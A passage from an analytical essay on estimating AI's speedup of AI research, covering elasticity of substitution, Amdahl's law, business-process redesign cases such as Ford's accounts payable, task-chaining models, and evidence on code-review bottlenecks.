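e = 1 + ln[ (s₁/(1 − s₁)) / (s₀/(1 − s₀)) ] / ln b

In the invented project, coding took 40% of the time before AI and became four times faster. The share of time spent on coding after AI then determines both e and the overall speedup.

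| Coding share after AI | e | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 0 | 1.43 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 1.56 |
| 40% | 1 | 1.74 |
| 73% | 2 | 2.2 |

The method tolerates some error in the shares. If the true later share is 30% instead of 25%, the speedup is 1.62 instead of 1.56. The result is much more sensitive to b. With the same shares of 40% and 25%, the speedup is 1.42 if coding became three times faster and 1.95 if it became eight times faster. So someone with limited time to make an estimate should probably spend it on measuring b. The calculation also assumes that AI caused the shares to change. A company's coding share might have changed anyway if it hired many engineers or bought far more computing power between the two dates.

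There is little direct evidence about e in AI research. Jones cites earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor on hundreds of scientific and technological fields, in which the median field had an e of about 0.5. That study was about how the people in a team combine, so it is weak evidence about how coding combines with planning. Kwa considers values below 0.5 implausible for Anthropic, given how much more code its staff now produce. Cunningham guesses that work done with language models mostly substitutes for other work, which would put e above 1. For a broad split between coding and everything else, values from 0.5 to somewhat above 1 seem reasonable to try.

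The assumption that e is constant is doubtful for tasks that people rarely did before AI. In Cunningham's example of turning lead into gold, nobody would replace steel with gold until gold became extremely cheap, so an elasticity measured at today's price would not reflect the switch. If people spent no time on a task before AI, the formula gives a speedup of 1 for every value of e, however useful the task has become.

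### The dispute over bottlenecks

People arguing about AI research speedups are often arguing about e, though they seldom use the term. When Greenblatt questioned the fourfold productivity figure for Mythos Preview, one reader replied that a whole company speeds up less than its employees do. If the company widens its tightest bottleneck fourfold, it will go about as fast as the second-tightest bottleneck allows.

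This is a stricter claim than Amdahl's law, because it also assumes that people stay in their jobs. In a team of ten that divides its work like the invented project, four people write code and six do everything else. If coding becomes four times faster and nobody changes jobs, the six can't handle more projects than before, so the team gains nothing. If people can change jobs, one coder can support the other six. Seven people then do the work of ten, so a team of ten achieves 1.43 times as much, as Amdahl's law predicts. The reader's point is therefore strongest in the first months after a new tool arrives, before a company has time to hire or retrain.

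Another reader objected to the fixed workload in Amdahl's law. They argued that doing more of the fast work can often replace some of the slow work, and that some of the slow work was optional and worth doing only at the old relative speeds. They accepted that the law holds for true bottlenecks.

In the invented project, researchers spend 4 hours deciding what to test. Suppose they could instead spend 2 hours deciding, write code for two designs, and use the results to choose between them, with no extra hours for running or analysis. Before AI, this would have added 16 hours of coding to save 2 hours of thought. With coding four times faster, it still adds 4 hours. It saves time overall only if coding is more than eight times faster. At sixteen times, it shortens the project from 25 hours to 24. The objection to Amdahl's law is therefore sound, but researchers may not make this replacement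 at current speeds, and e may rise as the tools get faster.

There is some sign that people are shifting their time to work where AI helps more. *My picture of the present in AI* puts the engineering speedup at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6, up from about 1.4 at the start of 2026, and lists this shift as one of the reasons. These are one observer's rough estimates, and they don't show how much of the rise came from the shift.

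A longer exchange concerned *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast by Eli Lifland and others. In it, AI speeds up AI research fivefold once it can do any coding task that the best engineer can, and eventually 2,000-fold. The forum post *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* objects that speedups this large require nearly every activity to get faster. In the comments, its author gave an example in which AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the workload, and AI barely helps with ten of them. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so progress can be at most 100 times faster.

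That limit is correct only if e is 0. For any e below 1, the limit is the untouched share raised to the power −1/(1 − e). With an untouched share of 1%, this is 100 when e is 0, but 10,000 when e is 0.5. By this formula, a 2,000-fold speedup is possible if e is above about 0.4. The formula alone doesn't make the 10,000 believable, because nobody has tested a CES function over changes of a thousandfold. Economists often estimate elasticities from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, as Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out.

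*AI 2027* had anticipated the objection. It imagines an AI that is far better than people at choosing experiments but no help in carrying them out. It argues that much better choices could more than double the pace of progress, even if carrying out the experiments takes half of researchers' time. This is true, and neither Amdahl's law nor a time share can account for it. In the invented project, choosing takes 10% of the time, so choosing instantly would give a speedup of only 1.11. But if better choices halved the number of experiments needed for a finding, the same hours would produce twice as many findings. An estimator has to measure this gain by what the experiments achieve. The forum post replies that progress is not simply the product of how well each activity goes, so better choices won't compensate for every slow activity. That seems right too. For example, better experiments don't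 help much if the team is short of data.

Greenblatt tested the objection on pure mathematics, which needs hardly any computing power. He would expect progress to be more than 1,000 times faster with a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians, all running at 1,000 times human speed. Mathematicians also do many different tasks, but the copies could do all of them. The CES formula is consistent with this, since with s = 1 it gives b for every value of e. The post's author accepted that the Amdahl argument had mostly rested on reading *AI 2027*'s definition of an AI researcher too narrowly. Greenblatt added that a shortage of computing power could still limit AI research.

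The two still disagreed about AI that is only partly capable of doing the work. Greenblatt argued that an AI no better than a person at some slow task could still do it many times faster. The post's author answered that speed doesn't help if the work is too poor to use. If a very fast system chooses poor experiments, for example, people still have to choose the experiments themselves. For a task like that, b is 1. Present-day estimates involve many such tasks, so the bottleneck objection matters more for them than for a forecast of full automation.

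Jones argues from a historical example that bottlenecks are strong and e must be low. Inverting a large matrix by hand would take an economist a lifetime, and a computer can do it in a minute, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. The example is evidence against a high elasticity. If this arithmetic had taken 10% of economists' time and become a million times faster, the implied speedup would be about 100,000 with an elasticity of 2, but only 4 with an elasticity of 1 and 1.23 with an elasticity of 0.5. It is hard to say which of the last two better describes economics since the arrival of computers, so the example isn't enough to tell whether e is 0.5 or 1.

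For a particular estimate, it helps to go through the slow tasks and ask whether the next project will need the same amount of each. A safety check that every model must pass before release is a bottleneck as long as the company keeps the rule, but a long planning meeting held to avoid wasting a week of coding may be shortened if that coding takes less time.

### Why the formula cannot represent task elimination

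The CES formula can describe a planning meeting that gets shorter as coding gets faster, but not a group that stops holding the meeting because its new process doesn't need one. Jones notes that with e at 1 or below, output is zero if the amount of any task is zero. At e = 1, for instance, the function multiplies the amounts together, each raised to some power, so a single zero makes the product zero. The form of the function makes every task on the list essential, whether or not the research actually requires it.

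No elasticity, however high, makes dropping a task on the list an improvement in the formula. With e = 2, output stays above zero when people drop a task, but it still falls. In the invented project, with coding four times faster, the formula gives a speedup of 2.2 with infrastructure help and 2.05 without it. Yet the project got 6 hours shorter once the rebuilt process no longer needed that help.

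Giving the eliminated task an infinite speedup works in Amdahl's law, but in the CES formula it represents an unlimited supply of infrastructure help, which people can then use in place of other work. With e = 0.5, the overall speedup is 2.37, which is too high, and with e at 1 or above it is infinite.

The estimator should handle the redesign separately. Without infrastructure help, the invented project takes 34 hours at the old coding speed, so the redesign alone gives a speedup of 40/34, or 1.18. Coding now makes up 16 of the 34 hours, or 47%. Putting this share into the CES formula gives the speedup within the new process, and multiplying the two speedups gives the total.

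| e | Old process, coding four times faster | New process, coding four times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.43 | 1.82 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.01 |
| 1 | 1.74 | 2.26 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 2.84 |

In this example, removing one 6-hour step raises the speedup by more than moving e from 0 to 1 does. An estimator could refine e for the old process and still miss this larger effect. The estimator can infer e from time shares, but finding out whether a step is still necessary requires looking at what it was for.

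An elasticity measured over a long period may already include the effects of some redesign. Forethought describes a hypothesis from another economist, Chad Jones, about why long-run estimates of the elasticity between labour and capital tend to be higher than short-run ones. A firm that suddenly has surplus workers can't do much with them at first because it has too few machines. Over the years, it invents ways of working that suit the new mix. Each way of working has its own production function, perhaps with a low elasticity, but anyone who fits a single function to the whole period will find a high one.

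Forethought applies this to AI research and suggests that fast AI researchers might reorganise the work in days or weeks instead of years. That is speculative, but the distinction matters for today's estimates. If estimators take a high e from long-run data and then multiply by a separate factor for eliminated steps, they will count some savings twice. Estimating e from time shares measured just before and after a new tool arrived, while the process stayed the same, avoids the double counting.

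## Finding the steps that can be removed or merged

To allow for eliminated steps, an estimator first has to find them. The share of time spent on each step doesn't help much, because people can spend many hours on a step that the result doesn't need. The best-known worked example comes from *Reengineering Work* (Hammer, 1990), an article by the management consultant Michael Hammer about companies that had bought computers and used them to do their old paperwork faster.

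### Ford's accounts payable department

In the early 1980s, Ford employed more than 500 people in North America to pay its suppliers. For each delivery, the department compared the purchase order, the delivery record and the supplier's invoice. It paid only if 14 items of data agreed, and clerks spent most of their time on mismatches. Managers expected better procedures and new computer systems to cut the staff by about 20%, to 400. Then they looked at Mazda, which had five people doing this work. Even after adjusting for Mazda's smaller size, Ford concluded that its own department was five times too big.

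Ford asked its suppliers to stop sending invoices. Under the new process, purchasing staff entered each order in a database, and a clerk at the receiving dock checked arriving goods against it and accepted them or sent them back. The computer matched three items instead of 14 and prepared the cheque. Where Ford introduced this process, the number of staff fell by 75%.

If the number of payments stayed the same, a 20% cut in staff would mean that each person handled 1.25 times as many, and a 75% cut means 4 times as many. A task-by-task estimate would probably have come out near the lower figure. It would have been based on how much faster a clerk could investigate a mismatch with a computer, which wouldn't have shown that most mismatches could be prevented.

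The factor of 4 is probably too high for the company as a whole, because it covers only one department. Receiving clerks had to learn to check shipments on a terminal, and purchasing agents had to record where each cheque should go. Hammer doesn't say how much time this took. If it was equal to the work of 50 people, the true factor was 500/175, or about 2.9. Hammer also made a living advising on such redesigns and had good reason to pick a striking case. strategy+business repeats the figure of three quarters, but it describes the Ford story as one of the anecdotes collected by researchers at Index, a consulting firm. Hammer worked with Index, so this is hardly independent confirmation.

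### A test for each step

Hammer advised asking why each step exists and what would happen without it. For example, if a manager has to sign every purchase request, one could ask whether the manager decides anything, and what would happen if they saw only requests above $500, or none at all. Regional offices at one insurance company sent reports to head office for years without knowing that staff there filed them unread.

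In a research project, the equivalent is to ask whether the finding would be missing or less reliable if nobody did the step. If so, the step stays on the list, and the estimator needs to know how much faster AI makes it. If not, the step probably exists for one of these reasons:

- **People hand work to one another.** A researcher writes a specification because somebody else will build the code, or files a request because another team runs the cluster. This work can disappear if one person, with agents, does both parts.
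- **People forget.** Teams keep notes and hold status meetings partly so that they can remember what they tried and why. An agent that can search the code, logs and old discussions may be able to find this when somebody asks.
- **People cannot afford to redo things.** A team may review a design for days to avoid wasting weeks of coding. As coding gets cheaper, there is less reason for a long review.

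The last reason depends on how serious a mistake would be. One manufacturer Hammer describes sent all purchases through a central department, which worked well for expensive equipment. But about 35% of its orders were for cheap items, and handling them often cost more than the items themselves. The company let its departments order those items directly and kept central purchasing for the rest.

For the invented project, the test gives roughly the following answers.

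| Step | Why it exists | What could change |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to test | The result needs it | Only its speed |
| Writing code | The result needs it | Only its speed |
| Reviewing and handing over | Catches errors, but also passes work to another person | The handover could go; some check has to stay |
| Getting help with infrastructure | Another team has the knowledge | Most of it could go |
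| Watching runs | A failed run is expensive to repeat | Could go if software stops and restarts failed runs |
| Analysing results | The result needs it | Only its speed |
| Reporting | Others need the finding, and people forget | Some could go |

Many steps have more than one purpose. An infrastructure team learns from help sessions what keeps breaking, and colleagues learn from code review how the code works. An estimator should therefore also ask the people who receive a step's output whether they use it. At Hammer's insurance company, only people at head office could have said that nobody used the reports.

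### How often redesigns succeed

The common claim that 70% of redesigns fail seems to go back to a 1993 book by Hammer and James Champy. Entrepreneur's *Debunked* quotes the passage, which gives an "unscientific estimate" that as many as 50–70% of organisations that try a redesign do not get the dramatic results they intended. According to Lean Blog's *Do 90% of Lean Transformations Really Fail?* (2026), academic papers were repeating this as an established finding within a year or two, usually as 70%. Hammer objected in a 1995 book that there was no inherent success or failure rate. Hughes's *Do 70 per cent of all organizational change initiatives really fail?* later examined five published versions of the claim about organisational change in general and found no valid and reliable evidence for it.

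A redesign can also miss a dramatic goal and still bring gains. *The Reality of Business Reengineering* (1996) describes how Pacific Bell redesigned the way it supplied Centrex, a telephone service for businesses. Costs fell by 36–50% in the regions that adopted a version of the new design. This was less than the company had planned, but those regions could still supply 1.6 to 2 times as much service for the same money. Lean Blog makes a similar point about a 2020 report by the consulting firm BCG, which said that 70% of digital transformations fall short. That 70% consists of 44% that created some value but missed their targets and 26% that created little value. Most of these scores came from executives assessing their own companies, so the true results may be worse.

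There is no reliable failure rate for discounting a planned redesign. It seems sensible to calculate the speedup with none, half and all of the planned removals, and to use the full figure only once people have stopped spending hours on the removed steps.

### Merging steps under one check

Hammer's other main case is about merging steps. At Mutual Benefit Life, an insurer, an application went through as many as 30 steps, 5 departments and 19 people, and typically took 5 to 25 days. Most of that time was spent passing the application along. Another insurer estimated that an application took 22 days but only 17 minutes of work. If those were eight-hour days, doing the 17 minutes instantly would have shortened the wait by less than 0.2%. Mutual Benefit Life gave each application to a single case manager, who used software to help with decisions. The average turnaround fell to between two and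 five days, and the company could handle more than twice as many new applications.

With AI agents, one person can similarly ask for the final result and check only that. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model when this is worthwhile in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*. In their model, a person can do a step by hand or have AI do it and then check the output. AI can also pass its output directly to another AI step without a human check. A "chain" in their model is a run of AI steps with one human check at the end.

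Suppose AI succeeds at each step with a certain probability, q₁ for the first, q₂ for the second, and so on. A person spends t hours prompting the AI and checking the final output, and if the output is wrong, the AI starts the chain again. The expected human time is then

t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

Adding a step to the chain takes no extra checking time, but it makes the whole chain more likely to fail.

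Suppose three steps each take 2 hours by hand, or 6 hours in total. AI succeeds at each step with probability p, and a check takes 1 hour whether it covers one step or all three. On average, checking every step separately takes 3/p hours, while checking only the final result takes 1/p³ hours.

| p | Separate checks (hours) | One final check (hours) | Speedup with separate checks | Speedup with one check |
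|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 4.3 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 0.9 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 4.4 |
| 0.99 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 5.8 |

The two arrangements take equally long when p is about 0.58. Merging saves time above that value, but below it the chain fails so often that a single check at the end wastes time. At p = 0.9, an estimator who measured each step separately would find a speedup of 1.8 for every step and report 1.8 for the whole process, even though the merged process is 4.4 times faster.

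Giving AI a step that a person does better can even save time overall. Suppose that p is 0.9 and the middle step takes only 1 hour by hand. If that step stood alone, a person should do it, since using AI would take 1.1 hours on average. But doing it by hand would split the chain, and the steps on either side would each need their own check, bringing the total to 3.2 hours instead of 1.4. Entering a speedup of 1 for every task that people still do better can therefore be wrong, even if the comparison for each task is right.

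The order of the steps also matters. In one of Demirer and colleagues' examples, each step takes 5 hours by hand, and managing one AI attempt takes 1 hour. AI always succeeds at half of the steps and succeeds at the other half only 10% of the time. With ten steps, the work takes 50 hours by hand. If easy and hard steps alternate, the best split between human and AI work takes 30 hours, a speedup of 1.67. If the five easy steps come first, one chain covers them all and the total is 26 hours, a speedup of 1.92. A list of tasks with time shares and speedups would be the same for both orders.

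A small improvement in AI can have a large effect when it makes a longer chain worthwhile. In another of their examples, a process has two steps, one of them hard for AI. As AI's success rate on a task of standard difficulty rises from 0.25 to 0.77, the labour cost falls from 18 to about 12.5. Chaining the two steps then becomes cheaper, and by a success rate of 0.9 the cost is only about 4.2. Extrapolating from the earlier fall would badly underestimate this later one. The cost ratios are not speedups, though, because the costs include wages and some of the saving comes from employing a less skilled worker.

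The model also includes the time people spend handing work over. A company can avoid a handover by giving both steps to one person, but that person needs more skills and costs more per hour. In an example with one slow, low-skill step and one quick, high-skill step, two specialists cost 26 and one generalist costs 36. AI then reduces the time or skill each step needs. Two specialists now cost 18 and one generalist costs 16, so the company gives both steps to one person, which removes the handover.

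Apart from such handovers, the model covers only merging. Demirer and colleagues hold the set of steps fixed, so the model can't represent removing a step, as Ford did when it abolished the invoice. They also assume that failures are independent and that a final check takes no longer than a check of the last step alone. In practice, agents can often repair one faulty part without starting again, which makes merging more attractive, but a mistake from the first step may be hard to spot in the finished output. In the three-step example with p = 0.9, merging remains the better choice until the final check takes about 2.4 hours.

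### Evidence that AI use clusters

Demirer and colleagues tested their predictions on about 18,000 tasks from 872 occupations in O\*NET. They used Anthropic's data on conversations with Claude to identify which tasks people use AI for, and had a language model put each occupation's tasks in a likely order. Tasks done with AI came in runs averaging 1.45 tasks. That was longer than in the 1,000 versions they shuffled at random, but an average this low means at least 55% of the runs were single tasks.

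They also compared similar tasks in different occupations. People were about 12 percentage points more likely to use AI for a task if they used it for the task just before, and likewise for the task just after. The difference shrank to 4–6 points when the comparison stayed within a group of occupations or a type of activity. In these narrower comparisons, AI use on tasks two places away made almost no difference. Among occupations where AI could help with the same share of tasks, people generally used it less where those tasks were scattered, although this result did not hold under a stricter definition of which tasks AI could do.

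This is modest support for the model. Demirer and colleagues don't claim that one AI task causes the next, and they can't tell from the conversations whether anybody checked the output in between. When they counted only tasks that AI had automated, the effects were smaller and often not statistically significant. The data also cover ordinary occupations, where most people were not running agents on long tasks. The study gives estimators a reason to record the order of tasks, but it doesn't provide a figure for how much time merging saves.

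### Less need to ask for help

The clearest public example of a disappearing step in AI research is technical support. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that researchers were posting less in one of the main internal channels for asking other teams for help. As far as the company knew, the questions had not moved to another channel run by people. Attendance had also fallen during the year at several teams' office hours for troubleshooting experiments, and one team had stopped holding them so it could work on other improvements. Fortune (2026) reported that several teams had stopped, but OpenAI's own account mentions only one. Over the same months, researchers used agents much more for technical help and for monitoring runs.

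It isn't clear how much of the fall in posts asking for help reflects eliminated work. Researchers still have to fix experiments that crash, but they now ask an agent instead of explaining the problem to a colleague and waiting for an answer. An estimate should therefore treat the explanation and the wait as eliminated and the troubleshooting as accelerated. The number of posts doesn't show how much time each part took, and it may have fallen partly because infrastructure improved.

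Agents have reduced other handovers at the company too. In a report on how its staff use the coding agent Codex, OpenAI found that over a quarter of what business staff did with it was engineering or coding. Some of these staff would previously have had to ask an engineer for help, while others would presumably have gone without the work. In an account of building software with agents, OpenAI describes a team whose members can review code changes but don't have to, because agents do almost all the reviewing. The bottleneck then became how much testing people could do. Removing a step can leave people with more work at the next one, and the estimate has to include that time.

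### A rewrite with one main engineer

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) shows what happens to handovers when one engineer directs many agents on a large software project. It describes translating Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, into the programming language Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of code, and the work took 11 days with Claude. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun and now works at Anthropic, estimates that it would once have taken a small team a full year.

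Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out how to translate common patterns, and Claude wrote up the results as a guide for the other agents. They tried the method on 3 of the 1,448 files. For each file, one agent wrote the new version, two looked for errors and a fourth made corrections. Sumner then ran the process on all the files, with up to 64 agents at a time, and spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and changing their instructions when something went wrong.

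A human team would have had to divide up the files, agree on conventions and review one another's work. Here agents did the reviewing, and a document replaced many conversations. Some coordination was still needed. Within minutes of the full run starting, agents were interfering with one another's unsaved work, and Sumner had to forbid the commands that caused this.

The project also removed work that was needed only because a rewrite would have taken too long. Many of Bun's crashes came from memory-handling mistakes that the new language prevents. Sumner had planned to reduce these mistakes with stricter coding rules and custom tools, because a rewrite would have meant a year without improvements for users, which he considered unrealistic. The rewrite took 11 days, which made that plan unnecessary. A list of the team's tasks from the year before would have included all this preventive work,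 and an estimator would have asked only how much faster AI could do it.

Sumner's figures imply a speedup of about 63 times if Bun's small team would have been three people working 230 days a year each, since the rewrite would then have taken 690 working days instead of 11. But this is uplift on new tasks, for a project that nobody would have started without AI. It is also about as favourable a case as one could find, because Bun already had a test suite with a million checks that worked for both languages, and few research projects begin with an automatic way to check whether the result is right.

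### Running several agents at once

Before June 2026, OpenAI's research agents ran for fewer total hours than its researchers worked. By mid-August, there were 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of running time each) for every human workday, which eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* puts at 24.8 agent-hours per eight-hour human day. More researchers were also running four or more agents at the same time.

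The figure of 3.1 is not a speedup, because it includes agents that other agents started, and because an hour of running time may produce much more or much less than an hour of human work. In Sumner's process, four agents worked on each file, three of them to find or correct the first one's mistakes.

Running agents in parallel does change the calculation, though, because an estimate from time shares assumes that tasks are done one after another. Suppose a coding task takes 2 hours by hand. With an agent, a researcher spends 15 minutes on instructions and checking, and the agent works for an hour. If the researcher waits for the agent, the task takes 75 minutes, a speedup of 1.6. If the researcher manages other agents in the meantime, the task takes only 15 minutes of their time, a speedup of 8. One person can keep five such agents busy, but a sixth would add nothing because the researcher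 would have no time left to manage it.

In the invented project, where coding takes 16 of the 40 hours, a coding speedup of 1.6 gives an overall speedup of 1.18, and a coding speedup of 8 gives 1.54, although the agent is equally good in both cases. An estimator should therefore record how much of people's attention a task takes, and count the agent's running time only if someone has to wait for it.

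AI can need considerable human attention even on tasks it completes successfully. Over six months, OpenAI found that more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours involved at least one human intervention. If half the tasks in the example each needed another 15 minutes, the coding speedup would fall from 8 to 5.3.

The higher speedup also depends on having enough independent work. A researcher can't analyse an experiment before it has run, and a single project may not contain five coding tasks that can proceed at once. A researcher who works on other projects while waiting will finish more projects in a month, but each one may still take almost as long from start to finish. A forecast that depends on elapsed time has to be based on the longest sequence of steps that can only be done one after another.

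### Removing steps from the invented project

With coding four times faster, the hypothetical project takes 28 hours. Now suppose the group gives its agents access to the cluster's logs and a standard way to launch jobs. The agents then solve most infrastructure problems, and researchers spend half an hour asking colleagues about the rest. Software stops and restarts failed runs, so nobody needs to watch runs in progress.

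| Task | Hours before AI | Coding four times faster | After removing steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to test | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Writing code | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Reviewing and handing over | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Getting help with infrastructure | 6 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Watching runs | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Analysing results | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Reporting | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 40 | 28 | 18.5 |
| Speedup | 1 | 1.43 | 2.16 |

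The speedup of 2.16 is above the earlier ceiling of 1.67 for instant coding because only 14.5 of the 24 hours of non-coding work remain. Removing these steps raises the ceiling for instant coding to 2.76. Even without faster coding, it would cut the original project from 40 hours to 30.5, a speedup of 1.31.

If the group achieves only half of the planned removals, the project takes 23.25 hours and the speedup is 1.72. These totals leave out any new checking that the agents' work requires, which would lower the speedup, and the time of the colleagues who used to answer the questions. If the infrastructure team spent 2 hours helping with each project, and that time falls in the same proportion as the researchers' own, the combined total drops from 42 hours to about 18.7 and the speedup is 2.25. In Ford's case, by contrast, the hours outside the department went up. An estimator has to decide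 whose hours to count before comparing the old process with the new one.

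## Counting the steps that redesign adds

The total of 18.5 hours for the rebuilt project covers only work that people did before AI. Agents also need instructions, supervision and checking, and someone has to set up the new process. An estimate based on earlier time shares gives these tasks zero or near-zero weight.

| Added work | Why earlier time shares miss it |
|---|---|
| Specifying tasks | People who wrote their own code worked out the details as they went, so the time counted as coding |
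| Checking results | The old share reflects less code, written by someone who understood it |
| Steering agents | Nobody did it before, and it comes in interruptions too short to log |
| Repairing errors | Much of it happens after the project ends, often on somebody else's time |
| Maintaining extra code | It builds up over months as the amount of code grows |
| Building the workflow | It seldom belongs to any one project |

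Specifying the task is the easiest of these steps to overlook. Eisele (2026) argues in *Code Review After Code Gets Cheap* that work with agents must be specified well enough that someone can check whether the result is correct. A researcher who writes the code for an experiment can start with a rough idea and notice along the way that two datasets overlap. If an agent writes the code, the researcher has to anticipate the overlap or catch it afterwards.

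### Adding the hours to the invented project

In Amdahl's law, a task with a share of zero contributes nothing, whatever value b has. The estimator therefore has to add the new hours separately:

speedup = old total / (hours of old work that remain + hours of new work)

Suppose the group spends 3 hours per project specifying tasks for its agents and 5 hours checking what they produce. The project then takes 26.5 hours, a speedup of 1.51, though this result depends heavily on how long the checking takes.

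| Hours of checking | Old work that remains | Specifying | Total | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.5 | 3 | 22.5 | 1.78 |
| 5 | 18.5 | 3 | 26.5 | 1.51 |
| 10 | 18.5 | 3 | 31.5 | 1.27 |

Amdahl's law gave a speedup of 1.43 when coding became four times faster and nothing else changed. The rebuilt process exceeds that speedup only if checking takes less than 6.5 hours. The simple estimate can therefore be too high or too low, depending on the checking time, which it leaves out.

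The figures 1.43 and 1.51 are so close partly by luck, because the simple estimate counts 9.5 hours that the redesign removed and leaves out 8 hours that the agents added. If the group had kept its old process and its agents had needed the same 8 hours of attention, the project would have taken 36 hours, a speedup of only 1.11.

These totals assume that the fourfold speedup covers the coding alone. If it was measured by timing everything a person does to get finished code, including instructions and checks, it already includes some of the 8 hours. Adding those hours again would make the estimated speedup too low.

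### The review bottleneck

Most published figures on checking measure how many changes people review, not how long the reviews take. They still show that review is under strain. The bottleneck Anthropic described has also appeared at companies that don't build frontier models.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Part of this increase was shared by everyone at the company, and the main estimate of the gain from AI is a factor of 1.46. Developers don't seem to have reached the target by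 splitting up their work, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

Reviewers could not keep up with the company's pull requests, which rose to 3.1 times their earlier number while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

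The company doubled its output per developer without doubling its careful review. To keep the old rate of commented reviews, each reviewer would have had to write about twice as many. An estimator who counts the rise in pull requests as a speedup is treating less checking as faster work. That may be fine if the missing reviews were unnecessary. He et al. found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, but they point out that this measure misses many defects, outages and maintenance problems.

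Open-source AI projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compared early 2024 with the second quarter of 2026 across 224 organisations. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code. Human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate on changes with signs of AI use and to 46% on the rest. Multiplying these figures suggests that comments per contributor stayed level or rose by perhaps 30%, while the code nearly tripled. The calculation is rough because it combines a median with a pooled rate, but it fits the three commented reviews a month at the software company. People seem to have a fairly fixed amount of attention for reading code.

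*What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports that at Meta, changes per developer rose by 51% in a year and the lines in each human-submitted change by 106%. Together, these imply about three times as many lines per developer. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and managers, 45% of whom called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. A company that sells automated review sponsored the survey, so the figure deserves some caution.

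### From code to releases

Review is only one of the steps between writing code and releasing software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the gain from AI tools remains after the later steps. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, and compared each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The figures below show the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

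| Measure | Level after adoption (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

An estimator could honestly report a gain of 180% based on commits or 30% based on releases. Demirer, Musolff and Yang explain the difference with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. The pattern for autocomplete fits an elasticity of substitution between that output and human effort of about 0.25. This is lower than the values of 0.5 or more that seemed reasonable for AI research, but it measures something different. A researcher can sometimes run an extra experiment instead of planning, but a developer can't write more code instead of doing the work of releasing a program.

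Bottlenecks probably don't explain the whole gap. AI tends to write wordier code, which inflates the line count. Developers may also put more into each release. The release figure leaves out the work of agents acting alone, because they can't publish releases. On the other hand, the extra software doesn't seem to have attracted many users. New apps became more common on three of the four marketplaces in the study, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of them. For a research group, the nearest equivalent of a release is a finished finding, and a speedup measured in commits is a poor guide to how many findings the group finishes.

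### Steering, repair and upkeep

People intervened in more than half of OpenAI's successful 4–8 hour tasks, so steering is common, but OpenAI did not publish how long the interventions took. The rate also excludes tasks that failed or had an unclear outcome, which take up people's time too.

Suppose a researcher gives agents ten tasks that would each take 6 hours by hand. The agents complete eight, each of which takes the researcher half an hour to specify and check, and four of those need another half hour of steering. The other two each take an hour of the researcher's time before failing, and the researcher then does them by hand. The eight successful tasks take 6 hours of the researcher's time instead of 48, a speedup of 8, but all ten take 20 hours instead of 60, a speedup of 3.

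Figures like these go out of date quickly. Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions and counted one as a success only if the user didn't need to correct the work. A measurement of steering time from the previous winter would probably be too high by summer.

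Repairs are harder to attribute. At the company that He and colleagues studied, bug fixes per developer grew to 2.6 times their earlier number, while all pull requests grew to 1.8 times. The additional fixes may have dealt with old defects that nobody had had time for, or with new ones in AI-written code. In the two weeks after making an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. That is mild evidence against a large increase in new defects, but it leaves out later repairs and those by colleagues.

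Upkeep is easy to miss because it starts near zero. If a researcher finishes one project a week, and the code from each needs 15 minutes of upkeep a month, then after a year upkeep takes 13 hours a month, or about 8% of working time. In one study, developers rewrote agent-written code more often than other code, but in an experiment, code that people had written with AI gave later developers no more trouble than code written without it. Much research code needs no upkeep because nobody uses it after the experiment, but upkeep is a more serious concern for extra code in a shared training system.

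### Whether people will go on reviewing

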